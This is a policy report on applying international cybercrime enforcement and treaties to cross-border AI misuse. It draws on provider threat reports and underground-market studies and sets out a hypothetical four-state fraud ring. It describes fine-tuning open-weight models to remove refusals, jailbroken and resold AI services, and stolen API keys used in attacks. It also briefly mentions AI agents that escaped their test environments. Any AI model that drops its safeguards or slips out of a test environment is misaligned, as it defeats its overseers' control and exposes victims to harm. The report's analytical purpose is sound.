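# What international cybercrime enforcement teaches about governing cross-border AI misuse

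## What is meant by cybercrime enforcement and by AI misuse across borders?

Cybercrime is crime against computer systems, such as hacking, or crime that depends heavily on them, such as online fraud. Cybercrime enforcement is the work police, prosecutors and governments do to find offenders, gather evidence, shut down the services offenders rely on and, where they can, bring people to trial. Much of this work is international, because an offender can use the internet to rob someone on another continent. The two main treaties are the Council of Europe's 2001 Convention on Cybercrime, usually called the Budapest Convention, and the United Nations Convention against Cybercrime (the UN Convention). The Budapest Convention is also open to states outside Europe. The UN General Assembly adopted the UN Convention in December 2024, and states began signing it in Hanoi in October 2025.

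AI misuse is a person's use of an AI model to commit or assist a crime or serious harm. Examples include having a chatbot write love letters for a romance scam or write malicious code. The definition excludes accidents and harm that an AI system causes without anyone intending it. Misuse crosses a border when the offender, the victim, the computers or the company behind the model are in different countries. States have twenty-five years of experience with cross-border computer crime, and the question is how much of that experience they can use against people who misuse AI.

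### Why the law reaches abroad and the police do not

Lawyers divide a state's jurisdiction, meaning its authority over people, things and events, into two kinds. Prescriptive jurisdiction is the power to make binding rules, and enforcement jurisdiction is the power to compel obedience to them through police, prosecutors and courts. *Jurisdiction in Cyberspace* (van Benthem, Kulesza and colleagues, 2024) explains that the classic statement of this distinction is a 1927 judgment of the Permanent Court of International Justice in a dispute between France and Turkey over a collision at sea. The court found no general ban on a state applying its laws to acts committed abroad, but it held that a state may not "exercise its power in any form in the territory of another State" unless some rule permits it.

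States have less freedom to legislate for the whole world than the 1927 court assumed. van Benthem and colleagues conclude from later practice that a state needs some link to the conduct, and they list five accepted grounds for claiming jurisdiction: the place of the act, the offender's nationality, the victim's nationality, a threat to the state's vital interests, and the nature of the crime (the universality principle). Both the state where an act began and the state where it was completed may claim jurisdiction based on place.

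Many states can claim jurisdiction over an online crime. *Sovereignty and jurisdiction*, a teaching module from the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC), gives examples of laws with broad reach. Malaysia's Computer Crimes Act of 1997 applies to people of any nationality, inside or outside Malaysia. Tanzania's Cybercrimes Act of 2015 covers foreigners abroad who use a computer in Tanzania to commit an offence, or who attack a computer there.

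So the victim's country usually has a law that fits, but it has no right to send a detective over the border to copy a disk or make an arrest. The newer treaty does not change this. In the Council of the European Union's text of the *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* (2025), article 5 gives no state a right to perform official functions on another's territory, and the search powers in article 28 apply only within each state's own territory. According to UNODC, police who remotely break into a foreign computer to trace an attack can also violate the host country's sovereignty if they act without that country's knowledge and permission. But Norway's Supreme Court, in a case about the music service Tidal, allowed investigators in Norway to collect data from servers abroad, partly because the company had given them its login details. Other states have not settled on that view.

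### How one state gets help from another

States usually get evidence from another country through mutual legal assistance (MLA). PILON, a network of law officers from Pacific island states, defines MLA as the formal government-to-government process for getting help with criminal investigations, prosecutions and the recovery of criminal proceeds. One government's central authority sends a request to another's, and police or courts in the requested country carry it out under their own law. The requested country can refuse, for instance if helping would harm its security. Because data may be lost while a request is pending, a state can first ask for a preservation order, which requires a company to keep specified data. A production order requires the company to hand the data over.

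Many states help another country only if the conduct is a crime in both, a rule called dual criminality. The UN Convention treats this rule as met if both countries punish the underlying conduct, even if they name the offence differently, and a state may choose to help even where its own law does not punish the conduct. The rule can still prevent states from helping in cases of AI misuse. The treaty lets a state limit its offence of child sexual abuse material to material showing an existing person, so a wholly computer-generated image could be a crime in the country that asks for help and legal in the country that receives the request.

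Extradition is when a state hands over a person at another state's request, to stand trial or serve a sentence. Deportation is a state's own decision to remove someone for immigration reasons. Some states will not extradite their own citizens. The UN Convention then requires them to submit the case to their own prosecutors if the requesting state asks. A safe haven is a state that is unwilling or unable to extradite or prosecute offenders who attack victims abroad.

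A takedown is a coordinated police operation to seize or disable the servers, domain names or accounts that a criminal service needs. Because this equipment is often spread across several countries, police in each country may have to act on the same day within their own territory. They often need help from intermediaries, meaning companies whose ordinary services offenders depend on, such as hosting firms, domain registrars and banks. A persistent concern about takedowns is displacement, which means that crime moves to another service, method or country afterwards.

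### Hosted models, open weights and what a provider can see

A modern AI model consists mostly of its weights, a very large set of numbers that developers produce by training the model on data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes them as the parameters that allow a model to process inputs and generate outputs. Anyone with the weights and powerful enough computers can run the model, so what happens with it depends mostly on who holds the weights.

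With a hosted model, the provider keeps the weights on its own servers. Users reach the model through an app or an API, which lets their software send it requests. Every request passes through the provider's servers under some account. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), the provider can therefore monitor use, cap the number of requests, spot unusual activity, investigate abuse, cut off a customer, improve the safeguards, or withdraw the model. But a provider that sees a request for a friendly letter about an investment may have no way of knowing that the investment does not exist.

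An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. People often call such models open source, but most developers withhold the training data and code. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, write partly from the developer's side, since the Chinese model company Z.AI co-produced the document. They warn that a developer that releases a model's weights can no longer monitor how people use it, detect patterns of abuse, trace a particular misuse to its source or withdraw the release. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, illustrate the last point with two OpenAI models. When outside testers found in 2025 that an update to the hosted GPT-4o flattered users and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the earlier version. It could not do the same with its open-weight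 gpt-oss-120b, which has more than 3 million downloads a month.

Sites that distribute models record download counts and often which model a new one derives from, as *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (2026) points out. Some developers also ask for contact details before a download. These records can help show who obtained a model, but they don't control what that person does with it. A site can also delete a harmful model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers deletion a significant barrier to casual offenders but not to determined ones, who can keep a copy or find one elsewhere.

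Fine-tuning is further training that changes what an existing model does. A hospital might fine-tune a model to write medical notes. Someone else can fine-tune it to stop refusing criminal requests, and Casper and colleagues report that thousands of open-weight text models have been altered to disable their safeguards. They argue that enough further training on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. Some hosted providers also sell fine-tuning, but they run the training on their own machines, so their staff can check the customer's data and shut off the resulting model. Nobody can make these checks when the weights have been downloaded. Filters that screen requests and answers are even easier to get around, because whoever runs the model can leave them out.

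The largest open-weight models take a lot of computing power and skill to run and fine-tune, so Tse and colleagues expect mostly well-resourced offenders to misuse them. Smaller models run on much cheaper equipment, so this barrier only partly limits misuse.

An open-weight model can also be run by a company that is able to monitor its use. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) distinguishes the developer who trains a model from the deployer who runs it for others, the person who fine-tunes it and the user who types the request. One company often fills the first two roles, but firms such as OpenRouter and Fireworks AI sell access to open models that others developed. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) treats calls to these firms like calls to OpenAI or Google, since they too pass through a vendor and belong to an account. The vendor may not use this position to prevent misuse. *Monet* (2026) matched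 3,930 entries in the catalogues of two commercial image-generation services, nearly all of them at one firm, to open models that people had tailored for harmful purposes.

The last category is wrapper services, which are paid sites or bots that resell access to someone else's model, often under a new name. If the wrapper uses a hosted model, the model's provider sees the reseller's account and a mixed stream of requests, and may never learn who the end customers are, but it can cut them all off at once by closing that account. If the wrapper runs an open-weight model on its own machines, only its operator can see the users, and the operator may be the criminal. The trade is opaque even when the customers are respectable. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined 17 unofficial resellers whose services researchers had used in their work, and most lacked a verifiable identity, stable infrastructure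 or disclosure of the model they were reselling.

### A fraud ring in four states

In a hypothetical case, a handful of people in state A run an investment scam. They keep their fake trading site and list of targets on rented servers in state B. The victims live in state C. The scammers use an AI model made by a company in state D to write the messages and keep up hundreds of conversations at once.

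State C has all the law it needs to prosecute the ring. Its citizens lost their money at home, and the UN Convention requires its members to criminalise dishonest deception through a computer system that costs someone their property. If all four states punish fraud, dual criminality is no obstacle. State A can also claim jurisdiction because the ring worked from there, and B might too if its law resembles Tanzania's. But C's detectives cannot make arrests in A or seize anything in B. They need A to extradite or prosecute the ring, and B to search the servers.

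Suppose first that the model is hosted, so the ring has an account with the company in D. The company may hold payment details, the internet addresses the ring connected from and any conversations still in its logs. It can close the account within hours, without waiting for a court. State C can ask D to have the records preserved and then request them through MLA. These steps may not lead to an arrest, because a careful ring can sign up with a stolen card. It can also open another account after a ban, though each new account gives the company another chance to detect the ring.

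Now suppose the model is open-weight. The ring downloaded it, fine-tuned it to stop refusing, and runs it on the servers in B. The company in D has no account to close and no conversations to hand over, so D can contribute little to the investigation. Any records the ring kept of how it used the model are on disks in B. The hosting firm in B could switch the servers off, but it probably knows only that a customer is renting powerful machines. If the authorities seize the servers, the ring can load another copy of the model onto servers in a fifth country.

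In an intermediate version, the ring pays a third company to run the open model. That company is in much the same position as the provider in the hosted version, so investigators again have an account to ask about.

### Why compare the two fields, and why hesitate

Cross-border misuse of a hosted AI model would be familiar to a cybercrime detective. For decades, cybercrime cases have normally involved offenders, victims and machines in different states. Private companies own most of the machines, so the police depend on firms that may be willing to help, indifferent or complicit. Copying malicious software costs almost nothing, as does copying a model with its safeguards removed.

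Rice and Lindsey Curtet (2025), in *Forging Global Cooperation on AI Risks*, make the fullest case for the comparison. They expected AI to make cyberattacks differ in speed and number and to let more people attempt them, but to leave intentions, targets and damage largely the same. They concluded that governments should try adapting existing cyber rules before writing new ones. Their forecast covered only the short term and dates from February 2025, which is old for this field. They were also encouraged by companies' success in tracking hostile uses of AI, but such tracking requires someone who can see the use, and hardly anyone can see it in the open-weight version of the fraud case.

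The first reason for doubt is that removing a model would also take it away from people who use it lawfully. A botnet is a network of computers that a criminal has infected and controls without their owners' consent. It has no honest customers, so a takedown deprives nobody of anything they were entitled to. The model that wrote the ring's messages is a general tool that also translates, teaches and writes software for a great many people who have done nothing wrong, and security staff use open-weight models to find flaws in their own systems. Criminal law already has some experience with dual-use tools, meaning software with both lawful and criminal uses. The UN Convention's offence of supplying hacking tools covers only programs "designed or adapted primarily" for certain computer crimes, and only where the supplier intends that use. That description easily fits a botnet's control software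 but not a general-purpose model, though a copy fine-tuned specifically for breaking into computers comes much closer.

A botnet also has to stay in contact with its operator to be useful, so police can disrupt it by cutting that connection. This doesn't work on a downloaded model, which runs without any connection to its developer.

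## How is AI being misused across borders, and with which kinds of model?

Most public evidence of AI misuse comes from companies that run hosted models, because they can see what their users ask for. Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Google (Gemini) all publish reports on operations they have caught. The most detailed, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Google's analysts also investigate break-ins at other organisations, so Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) includes an attack in which the offenders probably used a model Google did not make.

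International police bodies mostly describe trends. Europol's *The blueprint of criminal opportunism* lists AI among the things that help the EU's most threatening criminal networks expand while lowering their risk. Interpol's cybercrime director, Neal Jetton, said in The Cipher Brief's *Q&A* in late 2025 that the main trend was AI-assisted phishing, in which fraudulent messages trick people into giving up passwords or money. People with little technical skill can now buy such tools and commit fraud on a large scale. Interpol's constitution largely keeps it out of political and military matters, so it concentrates on criminals who want money. But many of the cases the AI companies report involve suspected government hackers.

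### Break-ins and extortion

In August 2025 Anthropic reported that criminals had used its programming tool, Claude Code, in an extortion campaign. They targeted at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions, according to HSToday's *Report Details How Cybercriminals Are Exploiting AI for Extortion, Fraud, and Ransomware*. Three months later Anthropic reported that a Chinese-backed group had used Claude against about 30 companies around the world and had broken into a few of them. The group relied on AI agents, which are models that carry out long series of steps with little supervision. The agents did 80 to 90 percent of the work, and people stepped in at four to six points in each attempt, according to MSSP Alert's *Google: Threat Groups Will Accelerate Their Use of AI in 2026*.

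By 2026 ordinary criminals were working in a similar way. ShinyHunters is a collective known for stealing data and threatening to publish it. Anthropic caught several suspected affiliates using Claude. One of them, a French speaker, had downloaded 1.8 million Android apps to search for passwords and keys left in the code. The affiliates' victims included an airline, an energy company and a French retail chain. After breaking into one software supplier, they took data belonging to about 200 of its business customers, and AI agents did nearly all the work.

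The affiliates also stole API keys, the codes that let a company's software use its paid AI account. They used one stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A French-speaking activist relied entirely on stolen keys for a month-long campaign against European political parties, media and think tanks, and broke into at least 14 of 42 targets. Stolen keys weaken the main advantage of a hosted model for investigators, because the account behind the attack belongs to another victim.

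Government spies used the same models. A group whose methods fit Russian state espionage targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Its agents checked whether security software could recognise its malware and, if so, rewrote the malware until the software no longer could. Chinese-speaking operators, probably in Changsha, targeted roughly fifty organisations in several parts of the world. Two of the operators were undergraduates. Anthropic usually knows what language such people write in, and sometimes much more, but a prosecutor who knows only that a suspect speaks French can't tell which country to send a request to.

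Google's cases are more varied. One is PROMPTSPY, a malicious Android program that sends Gemini a description of the victim's screen and gets back instructions on where to tap. PROMPTSPY has to stay in contact with a provider, which would not be necessary if it used a downloaded model. Google Threat Intelligence Group disabled the accounts and other assets behind it, but the operators had prepared for this by making it possible to send infected phones a new API key.

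The same Google report describes the first zero-day exploit that its analysts believed criminals had developed with AI. A zero-day exploit attacks a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about. This one let someone who already had a valid password skip the second login check in a popular server-administration tool. The analysts did not think the criminals had used Gemini. They inferred the use of AI from the code, which had textbook formatting, many explanatory comments and an invented severity score. Such clues can suggest that a model wrote the code, but they don't show which model, or whether the criminals used it through an account that a company could have closed.

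Attacks have also become faster. In September 2026, SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (2026) described how a criminal group called TeamPCP used an AI coding chatbot to plan, build and carry out a mass theft of login details in under six hours. Two months later, Google reported what it called the first fully automated AI cyberattack. Otto's (2026) *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* reports that the hackers used a system named exploit_agent, which worked quickly but left plenty of traces. Patches already existed for the flaws that one such system exploited, according to Markovic's (2026) *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, so organisations that had installed them were safe from that part of the attack.

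Hardly any of these reports identify an open-weight model. One exception is The AI Track's *Threat Actors Manipulating AI to ‘Enhance All Stages’ of Malicious Attacks*, which summarises Google's findings of November 2025. Google found that some malware, including families linked to Russian and North Korean groups, used AI models while running in order to write or disguise code. The models included Gemini and Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

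### Fraud and impersonation

The fraud that Anthropic describes in most detail resembles the hypothetical ring in the previous section. A studio in China built more than 20 dating apps aimed at people in the United States and advertised them as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 AI personas, which exchanged about 2.36 million messages with at least 25,000 people. Users had to buy coins to keep chatting. About a quarter of the profiles belonged to real people, whom the studio paid to make video calls and follow users on social media to avoid suspicion.

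The studio used Claude for the conversations, a small model from another developer to suggest replies to its paid workers, and an image model for the profile pictures. Its instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary companion app, and no single conversation revealed the payments or the deception. The studio also reached Claude through Chinese resellers that switched between accounts. Anthropic eventually uncovered the network, so a provider can detect this kind of fraud, but it has to look at patterns across many accounts.

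OpenAI's cases come from the same part of the criminal economy. Its June report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), covered ten operations, including deceptive employment schemes and a probable task scam from Cambodia. A task scam offers people easy paid work online and then gets them to hand over money. The October edition described an organised scam network, apparently also in Cambodia, that was trying to make its existing work faster and less error-prone. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) begins its case studies with romance scams.

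According to Jetton in The Cipher Brief, gangs in South-East Asia lure people with false job advertisements, traffic them to scam centres and force them to commit fraud. Some of the people using chatbots for these scams may therefore be trafficking victims, and their account details won't lead to whoever runs the scam centre.

### Sexual images

Anthropic's 2026 report covers seven kinds of harm but not sexual imagery, for which police cases provide some evidence. In February 2025 Europol announced 25 arrests in Operation Cumberland, a Danish-led investigation involving police from 19 countries. The main suspect, a Danish man, ran a website where users from around the world could see AI-generated images of child abuse for a token payment. Europol did not name the model used to make the images. It said a lack of national laws had made the investigation especially difficult, an example of the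 dual criminality problem.

In the best-known case involving adults, people used the hosted model Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to make sexualised images of real women without their consent. Indonesia and Malaysia then temporarily blocked Grok in January 2026.

Offenders can also use an open-weight image model through a company that could block their access, as with the commercial services in the *Monet* study.

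### The market for "unrestricted" AI

Criminals can buy AI services that promise not to refuse requests. These sell for $60 to $700 on underground sites, according to Kommersant's *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700* (2026), a Russian newspaper report on a study by the security company Positive Technologies and ITMO University. The researchers examined the leaked source code of one service, which had more than 4,000 registered users, of whom only about 200 had paid. If each paid once, between $60 and $700, the owner took in between $12,000 and $140,000.

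The product was also poor. The service used an ordinary open-weight model from the French company Mistral, with instructions to pose as an AI without restrictions. The advertisements promised automatic network scanning and viruses that constantly change their form. Neither feature existed, and the model mostly rephrased public articles about computer security.

Other accounts of this market are much more dramatic. Cynthia Kaiser, a former deputy head of the FBI's cyber division who now works for the security company Halcyon, presented a count of underground posts about AI tools at a conference in June 2026. Muncaster (2026) reports in *Infosecurity Europe* that the count rose from 38 in December to 1,486 in February. Sellers offered free trials, tiered prices and automated ordering through bots on the messaging service Telegram.

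The two accounts don't really conflict, because Halcyon counted posts and the leak showed customers. Posting an advertisement costs almost nothing. Kaiser herself explained that sellers run websites, Telegram channels and forum threads side by side in case one goes down. A single product can therefore produce many posts. Halcyon also sells protection against ransomware, and its count started from a very low base of 38. The count is good evidence that many more people are trying to sell criminal AI, but weak evidence that many more are using it or that it works. The same caution applies to one seller's claim that its tool defeats identity checks 92 percent of the time.

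Halcyon found that most offers on the market were for stolen accounts or jailbroken hosted services, meaning ones whose safeguards someone has bypassed, rather than open-weight models. A stolen ChatGPT account cost as little as 10 cents. *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow*, in National CIO Review, reports that Google's analysts saw prices for stolen AI accounts and developer credentials more than double in 2026. Rising prices are better evidence of demand than a count of posts, although prices would also rise if providers were closing stolen accounts faster.

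Some groups set up their own access to AI models. Google Threat Intelligence Group found a China-linked group using free software to pool Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts behind a single relay, which can hide any one user's pattern of requests. Some sellers of access also cheat their customers. A Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group offered cheap access to Claude but secretly passed the requests to a different model, and it stole its buyers' real Anthropic logins to sell to other resellers.

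### How far open-weight models trail

The Positive Technologies and ITMO researchers estimate that open-weight models match closed ones on hacking tasks after 5 to 13 months, as Kommersant reports. This is a single estimate with a wide range, and a model that succeeds on set tasks may still fail against a defended network. In early December 2026, Euronews' *OpenAI models crack UK's toughest hacking test in five hours* (2026) reported that OpenAI's hosted models had passed the hardest hacking test set by Britain's AI evaluators, who called the results "a floor, not a ceiling". If the estimated lag holds, anyone will be able to download a model of that ability by a date between May 2027 and January 2028.

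The lag may stay short partly because of distillation, which means training one model on the answers of a better one. Anthropic accuses several Chinese developers of doing this covertly, through thousands of fraudulent accounts. It attributes more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to Alibaba. It also accuses Zhipu, the company behind the Z.AI brand, of collecting answers to hacking problems from another American company's model before releasing a new model of its own. Anthropic competes with these companies, so it has an obvious interest in the matter. Its technical point is still important for enforcement, because the new model gains the original's abilities without its safeguards.

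A lag of several months may not offer much protection. Apart from one instance of distillation, Anthropic found no misuse of its most capable models, Fable and Mythos. The extortionists and spies used its weaker models. They relied on familiar methods, such as using stolen passwords and exploiting unpatched equipment, and AI supplied labour. An offender who needs labour more than advanced capabilities can use a year-old model.

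### Why the cases lean towards hosted models

Nearly all of the identified models in these cases are hosted, but the cases are a poor sample. Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel ones and that they aren't typical. Anthropic also analysed a broader set of 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. About 560 of them (67.3 percent) had used AI to make malware or other attack tools, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). But that is a share of the accounts Anthropic caught, and nobody knows how many it missed.

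Selection also affects how autonomous the attacks seem. AI carried out or coordinated most of the hacking operations in Anthropic's report. The researchers cited by Kommersant found autonomous or nearly autonomous action in only 5 of 55 documented cases. Those five included lawful searches for software flaws and tests in which AI agents escaped their test environment, so fewer than five were criminal attacks.

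Each provider also sees only the part of an operation that uses its own models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) points out that offenders may use different models at different stages. The dating-app studio did this. In another of Anthropic's cases, a platform for life scientists automatically sent a competitor's model the questions that Claude would refuse. Companies can share what they find, and Anthropic often did, but a downloaded model has no company that monitors its use and could share findings.

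Misuse of open-weight models is discovered mostly by accident. The Mistral-based service became known because its source code leaked. Anthropic learned of a phone-surveillance system for Mali's state intelligence service, which runs on local models, only because the engineer who built it used Claude for the programming. Anthropic banned him, but the system kept running. If he had written the software with a local model too, Anthropic would not have seen any of this activity.

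In August 2025 Anthropic suggested that its cases probably reflect how people misuse all frontier models. That may be true of other hosted models, but Anthropic's data can't show whether it is true of downloaded ones. Criminals may prefer hosted models, which are more capable and, with a stolen account, almost free. Halcyon's survey of the underground market suggests they do. But a market survey covers only people who are buying something, and someone who has downloaded a model and removed its safeguards doesn't need to buy anything.

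## What have the cybercrime treaties achieved?

An AI company can close an offender's account, but only a state can put the offender on trial. Treaties set the terms on which states help each other when a case crosses borders. The Budapest Convention has been in force since 2004, and most countries now have criminal laws that largely match its list of offences. The best study of its effects found fewer attacks on the countries that took part, though some attackers chose targets elsewhere. The UN Convention is not in force, and governments have not yet agreed how its meetings will work.

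### Common offences, police powers and cooperation

According to Vatis in *The Council of Europe Convention on Cybercrime*, the Budapest Convention aims to harmonise national cybercrime laws, improve countries' ability to investigate cybercrime, and increase international cooperation. Each aim has its own part of the treaty.

Every member of the Budapest Convention must make it a crime to break into a computer, intercept private data, damage data or disrupt a system. Members must also punish computer-related forgery and fraud, child sexual abuse material and large-scale copyright infringement. A further article deals with hacking tools. A shared list of crimes makes it easier to satisfy dual criminality, the common requirement that an act be a crime in both countries before one extradites a suspect to the other. In 2000 a computer worm from the Philippines infected machines around the world,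 and Philippine prosecutors had to drop the case against the main suspect because the country had no law against what he did. The Philippines has since joined the convention.

Articles 16 to 21 require countries to give investigators the power to use preservation and production orders, search computers, record in real time who is communicating with whom and, in serious cases, intercept the content. Most of these powers apply to electronic evidence of any crime, so they can help in a murder case as well as a hacking case.

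The convention's section on cooperation covers extradition, mutual legal assistance and urgent requests to preserve data abroad. Each member must also run a contact point around the clock. When Kazakhstan joined in October 2026, it assigned this role to its interior ministry's cybercrime department, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention on Cybercrime*. A Second Additional Protocol, intended to speed up access to evidence, had only four ratifications by mid-2026, according to the Council of Europe's *Cybercrime@CoE Update* (2026).

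According to the same update, Council of Europe conventions criminalise making, altering and distributing AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The Budapest text of 2001 already covers "realistic images" of a child who does not exist. But a state can opt out of that part by entering a reservation, a formal statement that it will not be bound by a provision. A treaty also doesn't make anything a crime by itself, so each member has to pass its own law.

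### How Budapest spread

Canada, Japan, South Africa and the United States helped the Council of Europe's members draft the convention. Any other state can join if the existing parties agree to invite it. At the end of 2025 the convention had 81 parties, 36 of them outside Europe, according to the list in the Council of Europe's *The global state of cybercrime legislation 2013* (2026). Only three African states had joined, signed or been invited by January 2013, but 18 had by December 2025. Asia has been much slower, with only 8 of its 42 states reaching any of those stages by then. China, India, Indonesia and Russia are not parties.

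As of early December 2026, the Convention on Cybercrime binds 82 states, though sources disagree about the number of parties that year. There were 82 on 6 May, according to the Council of Europe's *Papua New Guinea becomes the 82nd Party to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026). The Dutch Treaty Database shows that Seychelles joined on 17 September, and the Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026) confirms that Kazakhstan joined on 14 October. That makes 84 parties, but the convention doesn't take effect for Seychelles until January 2027 or for Kazakhstan until February.

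The convention has also influenced states that never joined. The Council of Europe reports that 85 percent of the world's states have used the convention as a guideline or at least as inspiration for their own laws. This measure is generous, since a state can qualify by borrowing a few concepts, and the Council is promoting its own treaty.

### From a Russian draft to a UN treaty

Russia was the only Council of Europe member that never signed the Budapest Convention. It objected to article 32, which lets police in one member state obtain data stored in another if someone legally authorized to disclose it agrees. Russia believed this violated its sovereignty. Alexander Seger, formerly the senior official of the committee that oversees the convention, has maintained that Russia misread the article, according to Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’*.

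Russia also wanted more control over information. An article in Just Security connects Russia's treaty campaign to an official doctrine, updated in 2016, that aimed to protect Russians from "harmful" information by putting the country's information space under full state control. In July 2016, Russia presented a draft convention at a forum for security chiefs in St Petersburg. It submitted a public draft to the UN in October 2017.

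In December 2019 the General Assembly voted to start negotiating a UN cybercrime convention, by 79 votes to 60 with 33 abstentions (ISOC Live, *The UN Cybercrime Convention Negotiations*, 2024). The talks ran from 2022 to 2024, and much of the argument was about how many crimes to include. Russian delegates rejected the word "cybercrime" in favour of crimes committed "through the use of" information technology, which could include online speech. According to Lawfare, a negotiating text from November 2022 had nearly 30 offences, and the draft of May 2023 had about a dozen. Some delegations tried to restore the dropped offences that September.

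Attempts to make the UN cybercrime convention cover many more offences than the Budapest Convention mostly failed. The General Assembly adopted the UN convention by consensus on 24 December 2024, and its final list of offences is close to Budapest's. Meduza reported in August 2026 that Russia planned to ratify the UN convention only with reservations, which is odd because Russia proposed it.

| | Budapest Convention | UN Convention |
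|---|---|---|
| Opened for signature | November 2001 | October 2025 |
| Status in December 2026 | In force; 84 states have joined | Not in force; 96 signatories, 3 ratifications |
| Offences | Hacking and related acts, forgery, fraud, child sexual abuse material, copyright infringement | Much the same without copyright, plus grooming of children, sharing intimate images without consent, and money laundering |
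| Members help each other gather electronic evidence of | Any crime | The treaty's own offences and any "serious crime", meaning one with a maximum sentence of at least four years |
| United States | Party | Has not signed |
| China and Russia | Outside | Signed, not ratified |

The UN treaty needs 40 ratifications to take effect. As of 4 December 2026, it had 96 signatories and three ratifications, according to Propp (2026) in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*. Propp notes that national ratification is slow. The signatories include Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and two-thirds of the EU's member states.

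Forty-five of the 96 had already joined Budapest. The UN Convention could therefore add most among the other 51, which include China, India, Indonesia, Russia, Iran and Cambodia. OpenAI traced at least one of the scam operations it disrupted to Cambodia. Some states want both treaties. Six weeks after Kazakhstan joined Budapest, its deputy interior minister presented a bill to ratify the UN Convention (Тастанова, 2026, *Нестираемый цифровой след*).

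Neither treaty would commit the United States and China to helping each other, even if the UN Convention were in force. The United States belongs to the Budapest Convention but has not signed the UN Convention, while China has signed the UN Convention but has not joined Budapest. This gap matters for AI misuse because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are American companies, and Alibaba and Z.AI are Chinese.

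Only Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam have ratified the treaty so far, and all three entered reservations. According to the Dutch Treaty Database, Qatar does not consider itself bound by articles 14, 15 and 16, which deal with child sexual abuse material, grooming and intimate images. Qatar said these articles conflict with Islamic law, national law and the country's values. They are the articles most relevant to AI-generated sexual images. Vietnam, which hosted the signing ceremony, declared that it will apply the treaty on the basis of reciprocity and its cooperation agreements with other states.

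### The human rights objection

Critics mainly object to the treaty's rules on sharing evidence. A state can ask for help with any "serious crime", and seriousness depends on the sentence in national law. A government that punishes insults to its president with five years in prison could therefore ask another country for an exiled critic's messages or chatbot conversations. The treaty also largely leaves safeguards on police data collection to each country's own law, such as whether police need a judge's approval. Tech Policy Press objects that states can define the vague idea of cybercrime in their domestic law. *Unlimited Evidence Gathering*, from the German technology site heise online, accuses the EU's governments of playing down civil rights when they authorised signing the treaty.

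On paper, the UN convention differs less from Budapest than this criticism suggests. Budapest's members also help each other with electronic evidence for any crime, however minor. Budapest relies on national safeguards too, though it ties them to human rights treaties. Under either convention, a state can refuse a request it believes is meant to punish someone for their political opinions. The UN text also has a general clause against using it to suppress human rights. According to CEPA, an American think tank, the European Commission defended the agreement as a stronger protection of fundamental rights.

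The right to refuse protects people only if the government receiving the request wants to use it. Canada can turn down a request for a dissident's emails. But if two governments both want the dissident in prison, neither will refuse, and the treaty gives them an agreed procedure and makes their cooperation look more legitimate. This risk is greater under the UN Convention because its signatories include more governments that jail their critics, though Budapest's members also include Azerbaijan and Türkiye.

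Russia and China argued that, whatever the merits of its provisions, the Budapest Convention is a tool for Western interests, and Lawfare reports that this argument appealed to many nonaligned countries. Its appeal is understandable, since a state that joins Budapest must first be invited and then accept a text that others wrote, while every state had a seat in the UN negotiations from the beginning. South Africa, the only African country involved in drafting Budapest, still had not ratified it more than twenty years later, but it signed the UN Convention on the first day.

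But many of the same countries still found Budapest useful. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Budapest to Hanoi* (2025) notes that Brazil and Nigeria joined it during the UN talks. Even the Council of Europe accepts that the UN treaty allows more countries to cooperate, though it warns that putting the treaty's safeguards into practice will be difficult.

### No agreement on how to meet

Once the UN Convention is in force, a Conference of the States Parties is supposed to oversee it. In January 2026 delegates met in Vienna to write the conference's rules of procedure but failed to do so. According to Ian Tennant of the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime, a civil society organisation, the talks broke down over whether companies, academics and campaign groups could attend.

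The EU, other Western states, Japan and some Latin American countries wanted open participation, while Russia and the African Group, represented by Egypt, wanted strict vetting. Opponents also wanted to keep outsiders away from the technical working groups and limit what they could discuss, especially criticism of governments. On the last day, the African Group formally rejected the chair's final compromise. The chair, Brazil's ambassador Eduardo Paes Saboia, told delegates that cybercriminals "are very happy with the result".

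The United States did not take part. The UN is so short of money that its budget could not cover a full week of interpreters, and Vietnam paid the difference.

The UN Cybercrime Convention still needs 37 ratifications, so the missing rules on outside participation are not yet delaying anything. The dispute over them still matters because the outsiders include the private companies that hold most of the evidence. Tennant's organisation says closed working groups have made it impossible to monitor whether states carry out an earlier UN treaty on organised crime. Informal talks continued during the year, but Anjum and Abdalla (2026), in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*, reported in late November that the participation rules were still in dispute, even as governments were already proposing a protocol with additional offences. The next formal session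 is in January 2027.

### Did Budapest deter attackers?

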